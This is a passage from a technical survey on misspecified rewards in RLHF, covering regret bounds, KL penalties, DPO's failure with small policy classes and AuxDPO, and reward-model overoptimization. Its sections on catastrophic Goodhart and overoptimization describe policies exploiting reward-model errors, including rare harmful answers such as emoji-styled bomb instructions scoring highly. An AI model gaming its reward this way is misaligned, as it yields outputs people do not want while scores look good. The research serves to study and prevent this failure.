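In ordinary prediction, where new outputs come from the same distribution as the n training examples, the average squared error is of order d/n + ζ², so the misspecification term ζ² is not multiplied by d. A learner that picks the highest-scoring outputs changes that distribution, and may choose outputs where the reward model fits worst.

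### Why more tests may not help

The learner may have to test far too many outputs to correct its mistakes. Du, Kakade and colleagues proved this for episodes of H steps in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Even if a linear function approximates the value of every action under every policy to within an error of order √(H/d), the learner may need a number of episodes exponential in H. This holds even when the learner knows the dynamics but not the reward.

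Lattimore and colleagues adapt the argument to a single step. One of k outputs has reward Δ and the rest have reward 0. Each output gets a random feature vector of length 1, and in high dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Now take Δ times the winner's feature vector as the reward weights. They predict Δ for the winner and, if d is at least about 8(Δ/ζ)² · log k, something within ζ of zero for every other output. The class therefore contains a function that is accurate to within ζ. The features are no help in finding it, because they have nothing to do with which output wins, and the learner must test about half the outputs on average. It follows that guaranteeing a loss below Δ can take at least

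½ · exp((d − 1)ζ²/(8Δ²))

tests. With 4,096 features and ζ = 0.05, this is about 390 million tests for Δ = 0.25 and about 10⁵⁵ for Δ = 0.1.

The example also shows that a small ζ alone is not evidence of good features. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, point out that adding more uninformative features is enough to lower the error. By their formula, 4,096 random features can approximate to within 0.16 any reward that is 1 for one output among a million and 0 for the rest. Learning becomes easy only when ζ√d is small, because random features can't make it small.

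Extra structure, such as sparsity, where only a few features matter, can reduce the amplification. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives an algorithm for the sparse case whose loss is of order Hζ, without the √d, from a polynomial number of samples. Lattimore and colleagues had earlier been "only modestly optimistic" that sparsity would help.

### Regret that never levels off

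For a learner that pays for its mistakes as it goes, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(dT · log(kT)) + ζ√d · T · log T.

The second term is linear in T. The example with one winner shows that a term like this is unavoidable, because for T up to about k/2, every algorithm has regret of at least ζT√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) on some problem.

This bound is for a fixed set of outputs. When the available outputs change with the prompt, standard optimism can do much worse. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and true weights (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the run, the learner can choose only between outputs with features (ζ, 0) and (0, ζ), and errors of size ζ reverse the sign of both rewards. The fitted weights therefore approach (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, the learner chooses between an output with features (2, 1), whose true reward is 1/2, and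 one with reward 0. It estimates the first output's reward at about −1/2, so it picks the other and loses 1/2 in every remaining round. This happens for any ζ above zero if the run is long enough.

They increase the bonus for each output by the most that errors of size ζ in past rewards could have changed that output's predicted reward. The regret is then of order d√T + ζ√d · T, up to logarithms, but the learner has to know ζ. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement and keeps the same rate.

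Misspecification doesn't always cause linear regret. If the best output has a reward at least Δ higher than any other and ζ is below about Δ/√d, the amplified error is too small to change which output looks best. In that case, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows total regret stays at order d²/Δ or less, however long the learner runs. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors on outputs further from the best and still obtains regret that grows more slowly than T.

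### What a KL penalty changes

Suppose for the moment that the learner already knows a function g in its class that is within ζ of the true reward r everywhere. Without a penalty it picks the output ŷ with the highest g. If y⋆ is the truly best output, then

r(ŷ) ≥ g(ŷ) − ζ ≥ g(y⋆) − ζ ≥ r(y⋆) − 2ζ,

so it loses at most 2ζ. With a penalty, the learner samples from the tilted policy π_g. The variance formula for KL regret limits its loss to η/2 times the largest variance of the error g − r. Since the error lies between −ζ and ζ, its variance is at most ζ², and

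J_η(π_η) − J_η(π_g) ≤ ηζ²/2.

With ζ = 0.05 and η = 10, this is 0.0125 per round, compared with 0.1 for the greedy learner. A single example comes close to both limits. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, with true rewards 0.1 and 0, and g assigns 0.05 to both. Because g scores them equally, the greedy learner may always give the worse one, losing 0.1. The tilted policy for g gives each answer half the time and loses 0.012 on the regularised objective. Part of this advantage comes from measuring the loss on a different objective. In plain reward, the tilted policy for g is 0.023 below the best regularised policy and 0.05 below the best answer.

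The advantage shrinks as the penalty weakens. The bound ηζ²/2 reaches 2ζ at η = 4/ζ, which is 80 in this example. For larger η, the bound for the penalised learner is also 2ζ, because an error of at most ζ in every reward changes the regularised value of any policy by at most ζ.

Even with a strong penalty, the total loss grows in proportion to T. A loss of 0.0125 per round adds up to 12,500 over a million rounds, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Using a better reward class does reduce it, and halving ζ cuts the bound to a quarter.

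### Learning with a known error level

In practice the learner has to find a good function from data. Hong and colleagues extend the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues to this case in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. Their learner also fits noisy scores by least squares, adds a bonus and samples from the tilted policy, but the bonus is larger. For each output, the learner calculates a width, the largest difference on that output between any two functions in the class whose squared differences on past outputs sum to at most λ. The bonus is ζ plus a multiple of this width, and the learner caps the total score at 1, the highest possible reward.

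The extra ζ is there because the best function in the class may itself underrate an output by that much. The theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ C · η · [d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²],

where Regret(T) is KL regret, N is the number of functions in the class, d is the eluder dimension and C is a constant. As in the correct-model proof, the loss in each round is at most of order η times the average squared bonus. The widths contribute the first term, and the added ζ contributes ζ² in each round.

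The second term appears to be missing a factor of d. Errors of size ζ in T past scores can move the fit away from the best function in the class by a summed squared difference of about Tζ², so λ must be at least that large. The squared width of an output tested t times is then about λ/t, which sums to about λ · log T. With d independent directions, the total is about dλ up to a logarithmic factor, and so at least about d · Tζ². The proof bounds this sum by a multiple of d alone, without the factor λ.

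The example with one winner confirms that some such factor is necessary. Let the reference policy be uniform over the k outputs and set η = 2(log k)/Δ. Always giving the winner earns Δ and incurs a penalty of (log k)/η = Δ/2, so the best regularised value is at least Δ/2. A learner that hasn't found the winner earns almost nothing, and in the first k/4 rounds it probably won't find it. Its loss per round is about Δ/2. For the largest Δ that the error level allows, this equals

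ηζ²(d − 1)/(32 · log²k).

With k = d⁴ outputs and T = k/4 rounds, the total exceeds any fixed multiple of the stated bound once d is large enough.

Correcting the sum gives a bound of order η · d · [log(NT/δ) + Tζ²], up to further logarithms. The misspecification term is then η · (√d · ζ)² per round. Fitting still amplifies the error to about √d · ζ, and the penalty makes the loss quadratic in that amplified error. With d = 10, ζ = 0.01, η = 10 and constants set to 1, the term is 0.01 per round, compared with 0.03 without a penalty. The penalty's advantage now disappears when η reaches about 1/(ζ√d), which is about 32 in this example. The misspecification term exceeds the logarithmic one after about log(NT/δ)/ζ² rounds, or 12,000 rounds if the logarithm is 30 and ζ is 0.05.

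### Errors that build up over an episode

For episodes of H steps, Hong and colleagues measure ζ separately at each step. The function class must come within ζ of the current reward plus the regularised value of everything that follows, where the learner calculates that value from its own estimates for the next step. The stated bound is of order

ηH² · d · log(NT/δ) + ηH³ · Tζ²,

with some logarithmic factors simplified and d summed over the steps.

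The factor H³ arises because errors at later steps also affect the value estimates at earlier steps. The error in an action's estimated value is at most the sum of the errors at that step and all later steps. The square of a sum of up to H errors is at most H times the sum of their squares. Summing over the H steps where the learner makes a choice raises the factor to H², and the H separate errors of size ζ in each episode raise it to H³.

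For H = 10, ζ = 0.05, η = 1 and constants set to 1, the misspecification term is 2.5 per episode, out of a maximum reward of 10. At η = 4 the term reaches 10, so the bound is uninformative. The multi-step proof bounds its widths as the single-step proof does, so it has the same gap, and the correct dependence on d may be worse than stated. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on H can be improved, and they have no matching lower bound.

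### When ζ is large or unknown

ζ is a maximum over all prompts and outputs, so a single badly misjudged answer can determine it. A language model can produce many strings that nobody would want, and a reward model may be far off on some of them without affecting any sensible policy. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) notes that a uniform error can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign problems. ζ also includes harmless errors. If a reward model overrates every answer to some prompt by 0.3, ζ may be 0.3, but the tilted policy doesn't change.

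Some work without a KL penalty uses milder measures. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the uniform limit with a local one, which constrains the error only where the policies under consideration go. Hong and colleagues name a measure based on the learner's own policy as a direction for future work. (Errors that are small only on average over the training data cause different problems.)

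The algorithm also needs ζ as an input, which the learner can't observe directly in the data. If the learner's value is too low, the scores may fall below the true rewards and the proof fails. A value twice as high as necessary quadruples the misspecification term. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with a geometric series of candidate values and choosing among them with a model-selection method, as in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*. For a million rounds, eleven copies would suffice, with values of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to about 1/1,000, because Tζ² is then about 1. Hong and colleagues do not calculate how much regret the selection adds. If it added √T, the logarithmic rate would be lost even in a correctly specified problem.

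The proof also assumes that the noise in the scores has light tails, meaning large deviations are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Hong and colleagues caution that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make a KL penalty ineffective.

### From scores to comparisons

The theorem applies to a learner that sees a score for each output, while RLHF uses comparisons. Logarithmic bounds for comparisons exist when the model is correct, but Hong and colleagues list preference feedback under misspecification as an open problem. The nearest results each cover only part of this problem. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) fits a neural network to human preferences by maximum likelihood and includes the network's approximation error in its bound, but it estimates the value of a given policy from fixed data and does not bound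 regret. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies regret from comparisons for general reward classes, but it assumes that the class contains the true reward.

The link function would complicate a direct extension. If two rewards are each off by ζ, their difference is off by up to 2ζ. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the predicted win rate is off by at most ζ/2. Converting this error back into an error in the reward difference can multiply it by κ, the largest inverse slope, giving up to κζ/2. For rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 and the error is at most about 2.5ζ, not much more than the original 2ζ. For rewards between −5 and 5, κ is 22,028, and a penalised learner's loss would contain κ². Such a proof would therefore be informative only for a narrow range of rewards, unless the learner could choose comparisons between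 outputs of similar quality.

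## When the policy class is too small for direct preference optimisation

DPO fits the preference labels using the reward that each policy π implies, (1/η) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so it can only represent rewards implied by some policy in its class. If the true reward is not one of these, DPO can return a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

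### Why the equivalence needs every policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the learner can choose any distribution over outputs, including the tilted policy π_η. Real language models don't have this freedom. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters can't set all their probabilities independently.

Suppose the class lacks π_η. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model then picks the policy in the class with the highest value of J_η. By the KL-gap identity, this is the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_η). DPO picks a policy by a different criterion, which Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee work out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Let n_ab be the share of comparisons that are between outputs a and b, P⋆(a beats b) the true probability that a wins, and P_π(a beats b) the probability under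 the reward that π implies. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

Σ n_ab · KL( P⋆(a beats b) ‖ P_π(a beats b) ),

summed over all pairs and prompts. The proof is short. The expected log loss on a pair equals this divergence plus the entropy of the true labels, and the entropy doesn't depend on the policy.

DPO thus projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that policies in the class can imply, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. If the class contains π_η, the divergence at π_η is zero on every pair, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the weights determine which errors remain.

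### How perfect labels can make a policy worse

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three outputs, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the outputs with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each output has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2. The class contains good policies, since as θ falls towards minus infinity, the policy produces the second output almost every time and its expected reward approaches 3.

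Up to a constant shift, the implied rewards of outputs 1, 2 and 3 are θ/η, −θ/η and 0. A positive θ ranks the outputs in the order 1, 3, 2, and a negative θ ranks them 2, 3, 1. The true order is 2, 1, 3, which no value of θ can produce.

Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between outputs 1 and 3. Output 1 has a reward higher by 1, so it wins 73% of the time, and DPO matches this win rate by setting θ/η close to 1. At η = 0.5, the probabilities of outputs 1, 2 and 3 become 51%, 19% and 31%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. Raising θ makes output 1 more likely relative to output 3, but it also makes output 2 less likely, and there are too few comparisons with output 2 to prevent this.

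Any positive θ gives an expected reward below 2 in this example. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because θ grows in proportion to η and the policy then gives output 1 almost every time. It earns about 2 when it could have earned 3. A learner that used this policy in every round would have linear regret.

The dataset has to be quite lopsided for this to happen. From the slope of the loss at θ = 0, DPO moves in the wrong direction when

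n₁₃ > 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃.

If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of outputs 1 and 3 must be at least 3.65 times as common as either. When the two sides are equal, DPO doesn't move. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) already contained a three-output example in which DPO never leaves the uniform policy. If the uniform reference policy generates both outputs of every pair, all three pairs are equally common and DPO moves in the right direction. The risk is greater when the pairs come from another source, such as an existing dataset.

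Poor coverage, the usual cause of trouble with fixed data, doesn't explain the failure. The reference policy gives each of the three outputs probability 1/3, so no policy's probability ratio to it can exceed 3. The labels also follow a reward exactly, so the failure isn't caused by preferences that no reward can represent.

### What two-stage RLHF does with the same policies

A reward model that can score the three outputs separately fits all three win rates at once, however unevenly the comparisons are spread. The second stage then maximises the regularised objective over θ. Near θ = 0 this objective is approximately

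2 − θ/3 − θ²/(3η).

The linear term is negative because raising θ shifts probability from output 2 to output 1, whose reward is lower by 1. This approximation is maximised at θ = −η/2, so two-stage RLHF moves in the opposite direction from DPO. At η = 0.5 the exact maximum is at θ = −0.33, where the expected reward is 2.13.

With an accurate reward model and exact optimisation, the second stage of RLHF can never reduce the expected reward below that of the reference policy. The reference policy is in the class and has no penalty, so the policy that RLHF chooses must have at least as high an expected reward, even after subtracting its own penalty. DPO lacks this guarantee because its loss measures only how well the implied reward predicts the labels.

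### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, that keeps DPO's single training stage. It gives each output in the dataset an extra number δ, an offset that it adds to the output's implied reward when fitting the labels. If these offsets could take any values, they could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

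E_ref[δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The left-hand side is the direction in which the expected reward would rise fastest at the reference policy if δ were the reward. The permitted offsets are thus the parts of a reward that give the policy no reason to move, at least at first.

In the three-output example, the condition requires outputs 1 and 2 to have the same offset c. Output 3's offset can be set to zero, since only differences matter. The true rewards of outputs 1 and 2 are 1 and 2 above that of output 3, so a perfect fit requires

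θ/η + c = 1 and −θ/η + c = 2.

The solution is c = 1.5 and θ = −η/2. All three win rates now fit exactly, so the weights no longer affect the answer. The table compares the methods at η = 0.5 with unlimited labels.

| Method | θ | Probability of the best output | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between outputs 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 19% | 1.88 |
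| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.21 | 41% | 2.08 |
| AuxDPO | −0.25 | 42% | 2.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 45% | 2.13 |

AuxDPO doesn't quite reach the RLHF solution because the condition on the offsets uses the gradient at the reference policy. By the theorem, the two solutions agree up to a small error when the penalty is strong enough. The difference grows as the penalty weakens. At η = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the exact RLHF solution is about −1.0.

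In a simulation with 50 comparisons of outputs 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, DPO lowered the expected reward from 2 to 1.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 2.20. These figures match a calculation with η = 1 and exact win rates. With ordinary label noise, the standard error of AuxDPO's θ would be about 0.4, nearly as large as θ, because only ten of the 60 comparisons involve output 2. AuxDPO's result doesn't depend on the weights when labels are unlimited, but the method still needs enough comparisons of the rare pairs.

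For language models, AuxDPO learns two offsets per comparison, one for each output, and replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models and two benchmarks. The first, MMLU-Pro, contains about 12,000 exam-style questions with ten options each. The researchers used the correct option as the preferred output and a wrong one as the rejected output. The second, RewardBench 2, has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. A comparison counted as correct when the model gave the preferred output a higher probability than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training.

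| Model | Benchmark | Trained on part of the benchmark: DPO | Same: AuxDPO | Trained on UltraFeedback, a separate dataset: DPO | Same: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
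| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. In one of them, IPO, another variant of DPO, did better than AuxDPO (14.6 against 12.5 for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback). AuxDPO also beat DPO on the answers that the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

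If a small policy class is what limits DPO, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. This matches the experiments, where AuxDPO did much better than DPO when training adjusted only the last layer or a small add-on to it. But these experiments compare AuxDPO only with DPO and its variants, so they don't show whether it gets close to two-stage RLHF on real models. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

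### How many comparisons each pipeline needs

With limited data, the size of each class also affects how many labels the learner needs. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two pipelines when rewards are linear in d_R features and policies are log-linear in d_P features. Log-linear means that an output's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of its features, as in the three-output example. They first assume that the reward class contains the true reward, that the policy class contains the tilted policy, and that the learner solves every optimisation problem exactly. With n comparisons, the loss on the regularised objective is of order

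- √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF, and
- η · d_P/n for DPO,

apart from factors for coverage and the flat link. In plain reward, each pipeline can lose up to a further (1/η) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) to the penalty.

RLHF has the better bound until the number of comparisons, n, reaches about η²d_P²/d_R. With η = 1, the bounds cross at one comparison per dimension if the dimensions are equal, and at 100,000 comparisons if there are 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have more dimensions than there are comparisons, which favours RLHF.

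If the goal is plain reward, RLHF can drop the penalty, but DPO's bound grows with η. The best compromise for DPO is η of order √(n/d_P), which gives a loss of order √(d_P/n). The two rates then differ only in their dimensions, and RLHF has the better bound when the reward is simpler than the policy. This is more likely in longer episodes. For example, a robot's reward may depend only on where it ends up, while its policy must specify what to do in every state. Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to such problems when the dynamics are deterministic.

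DPO's apparent advantage for large n is less convincing. Suppose the two pipelines use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear with parameters θ_ref. The tilted policy for reward weights ω then has parameters θ_ref + ηω. Substituting these into the DPO loss gives exactly the reward model's loss, so the two pipelines return the same policy from the same data, unless limits on the size of the parameters prevent it. The difference between √(d/n) and ηd/n must therefore come from the analysis. The variance formula for KL regret gives two-stage RLHF a rate of 1/n as well.

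The advantage of a simpler reward has stronger support. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order (k log d)/n, compared with d/n for DPO. If d = 4,096, k = 10 and the constants are 1, DPO needs about 49 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

### Which class is too small

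Nika and colleagues also study what happens when the reward class has misspecification level ζ. The bound for two-stage RLHF then gains a term 2ζ, which more data doesn't reduce. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ζ and a term of order

(1/η) · KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π_η),

where π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy. If the divergence stays bounded, raising η in proportion to √n makes this term vanish as data accumulate.

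This result applies when the reward class is too small but the policy class isn't, because Nika and colleagues still assume that the policy class contains π_η. Under that assumption, DPO can represent its target and isn't misspecified. The three-output example violates the assumption. When nearly all comparisons in that example are between outputs 1 and 3, DPO loses at least 1 in plain reward for every η, so raising η doesn't fix the problem of a policy class that is too small.

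Shi and colleagues compare the pipelines for each combination of classes. The table assumes exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons of every pair, and ranks policies by the regularised objective.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the tilted policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both pipelines find the tilted policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
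| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can be better |

The second row holds because RLHF with the true reward finds the best policy in the class, so DPO can do no better. In the third row, DPO finds the tilted policy, which no policy can beat.

If both classes are too small and the reward class consists of exactly the rewards that the policies can imply, the two pipelines again return the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, which collects new comparisons from its current policy, can then outperform both. The new comparisons change the weights in the projection, so the fit improves on the outputs the policy now produces. This case may matter in practice because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model.

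DPO can fail to favour the answers people prefer even when the policy class contains every distribution. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when the reference policy strongly favours the worse answer. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1 and the reference policy gives the worse one ten times as often, the tilted policy with η = 1 still gives it 3.7 times as often. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the policy continues to favour the rejected answer. Two-stage RLHF with the same penalty has the same tilted policy as its target, so switching to it wouldn't help. A weaker penalty would help, and in this example the better answer becomes the more likely one once η exceeds 2.3.

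## When a reward model is accurate on average but wrong where the policy goes

Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward 1 and a bad answer with reward 0, and the bad answer makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad one by 1, so its average error on the data is only 0.001. Both answers get a score of 1, so a policy that maximises the score may always give the bad answer and lose 1 every time. If the model overrated the bad answer by slightly more than 1, the policy would certainly do this. The uniform error ζ is 1 here, so bounds based on ζ guarantee nothing, but a developer who looks only at the average error would think the reward model is excellent.

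### When a small average error is enough

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in work for the machine-learning conference ICML, asked which datasets rule out this kind of failure. They measure a policy's suboptimality as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst policy, so it lies between 0 and 1. Let D be the distribution of prompts and outputs in the data, and fix a tolerated error ε and a tolerated loss L. D is "safe" if the normalised suboptimality of π̂ is below L for every reward model r̂ and every policy π̂ such that

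- the average of |r̂ − r| under D is at most ε times the range of the true reward r, and
- π̂ maximises the expected value of r̂, minus a penalty if there is one.

A single harmful reward model within the error limit makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

Without a penalty, any D that gives every output a positive probability is safe once ε is small enough. For one prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the reason is simple. Before an answer that is worse than the best by L can get the top score, the errors on those two answers must add up to at least L. If D_min is the smallest probability of any output in the data, these errors contribute at least L · D_min to the average. D is therefore safe whenever ε is below L · D_min. For longer processes, where γ is the factor by which each step's reward is discounted relative to the one before, Fluri and colleagues prove that D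 is safe if

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] · [range of J / range of r] · D_min · L,

and that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

The difficulty is that D_min can be extremely small. In the opening example, the bad answer is worse by 1 and has a probability of 0.001, so any average error below 0.001 rules out the failure. But a language model has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, and no training run could make the average error that small.

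### Why no fixed error is enough

In practice, a developer stops training the reward model at some achievable error ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data distribution D is then unsafe if some policy has normalised suboptimality of at least L and the outputs it uses have a total probability below ε under D. Their proof constructs a reward model that raises the score of each of those outputs to the highest true reward and scores every other output correctly. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy maximises its score.

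No dataset is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share an output. The probabilities of their outputs in the dataset add up to at most 1, so the outputs of at least one policy have a total probability of ε or less. For ε = 0.01, a hundred policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles, such as with a cat emoji replacing every space, and no dataset can make all of them common.

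These are worst-case results, and they don't measure how often training produces a harmful exception. A reward model that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English may well penalise them when they contain emojis too. Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test for safety when there is no penalty. The test is a set of linear inequalities in D, but a developer can't apply it because the coefficients depend on the true reward.

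### Adding a KL penalty

A penalty weakens the positive result. If the data cover every output and the reference policy is not already the best penalised policy, a small enough ε guarantees only that the trained policy has lower suboptimality than the reference policy. No stronger guarantee can hold in general, because the penalty prevents even a learner that knows the true reward from reaching π⋆.

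The negative result still holds in a modified form. For any deterministic policy with normalised suboptimality 1, there is a finite constant C, depending on the problem, L and the penalty, such that D is unsafe whenever the policy's outputs have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C). With the penalty, the reward model must overrate those outputs by more, so they must be rarer for the average error to stay within ε.

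In the opening example, let the reference policy generate the data and give the bad answer with probability p. The tilted policy gives the bad answer half the time if the model overrates it by

1 + (1/η) · log((1 − p)/p).

With η = 1 and p = 0.001, the required error is 7.9 on the bad answer and 0.008 on average. With p = 0.000001, it is 14.8 on the bad answer and 0.000015 on average. As p shrinks, the required error on the bad answer grows like log(1/p), much more slowly than 1/p.

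A version of the theorem covers the standard pipeline, with Bradley–Terry comparisons of outputs from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives every output a positive probability, and every prompt has some low-reward output with a low enough probability. Then a reward model can predict people's choices to within ε on average while the penalised policy still has normalised suboptimality of at least L. Comparisons make such errors harder to notice, because an inflated score can change a predicted win rate by at most 1.

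Capping the scores at 1 helps in the opening example. The two answers would tie, and the tilted policy would give the bad one only 0.1% of the time, as the reference policy does. The cap doesn't help in Huang and colleagues' rare-answer example, because the best common answer has a reward of only 1/2, so a rare bad answer can score higher without exceeding 1.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Without a cap, a KL penalty of any strength can fail if very large errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned or "proxy" reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. They prove that if the proxy reward of the reference policy's outputs is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from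 the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

A version of their construction shows how. Suppose that an output from the reference policy has an error above t with probability t⁻³. The new policy raises the total probability of these outputs to 1/√t and keeps their relative proportions. The proxy reward then rises by at least about t · (1/√t) = √t. The KL divergence is about

(1/√t) · log(t^(−1/2)/t⁻³) = 2.5 · log(t)/√t,

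which tends to zero as t grows.

| t | New probability of an error above t | Gain in proxy reward, at least | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 |

If the true reward V is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The result also holds for language models that generate text one token at a time, because the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

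Training may not end up at such a policy. The penalised objective has no maximum here, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case the true reward may also improve.

With an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same construction gives a KL divergence of about √t, which is as large as the gain in proxy reward. A strong enough KL penalty then outweighs the gain.

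### Why light tails are not sufficient

Light tails rescue the guarantee if the error is also independent of the true reward. Suppose that V and X are independent and that their tails fall faster than any exponential. The tilted policy multiplies an output's probability by e^(η(V+X)), which splits into e^(ηV) · e^(ηX). It therefore selects for true reward exactly as it would without any error, and if V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as η rises. If V and X are both normal with variance 1, for example, each rises by η at a KL divergence of η². The true reward then grows as √KL, compared with √(2·KL) for a perfect reward model. (Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for all light tails, but with an exponential tail the objective has no maximum once η is too large.)

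Independence is essential, as their counterexample shows. Let V be standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise the error is zero. The error is then light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. Among outputs with very high proxy rewards, however, nearly all come from the middle group, because a large error is much more common than an equally large V. However high the learner sets the threshold, the average true reward of the outputs above it can't rise beyond about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the middle group a high threshold favours outputs with V near 1.)

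Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. A search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that a policy producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so heavier tails may exist. If errors are light-tailed in practice, trouble is more likely to come from dependence between the error and the true reward.

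### Measuring true reward during optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a proxy. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

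The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL and fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b), so halving b with a fixed doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies were barely better than chance.

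In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted only like early stopping and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that if the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rises. The gold score did fall, which is evidence that the errors are dependent, heavy-tailed or both. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits win rates for methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model.

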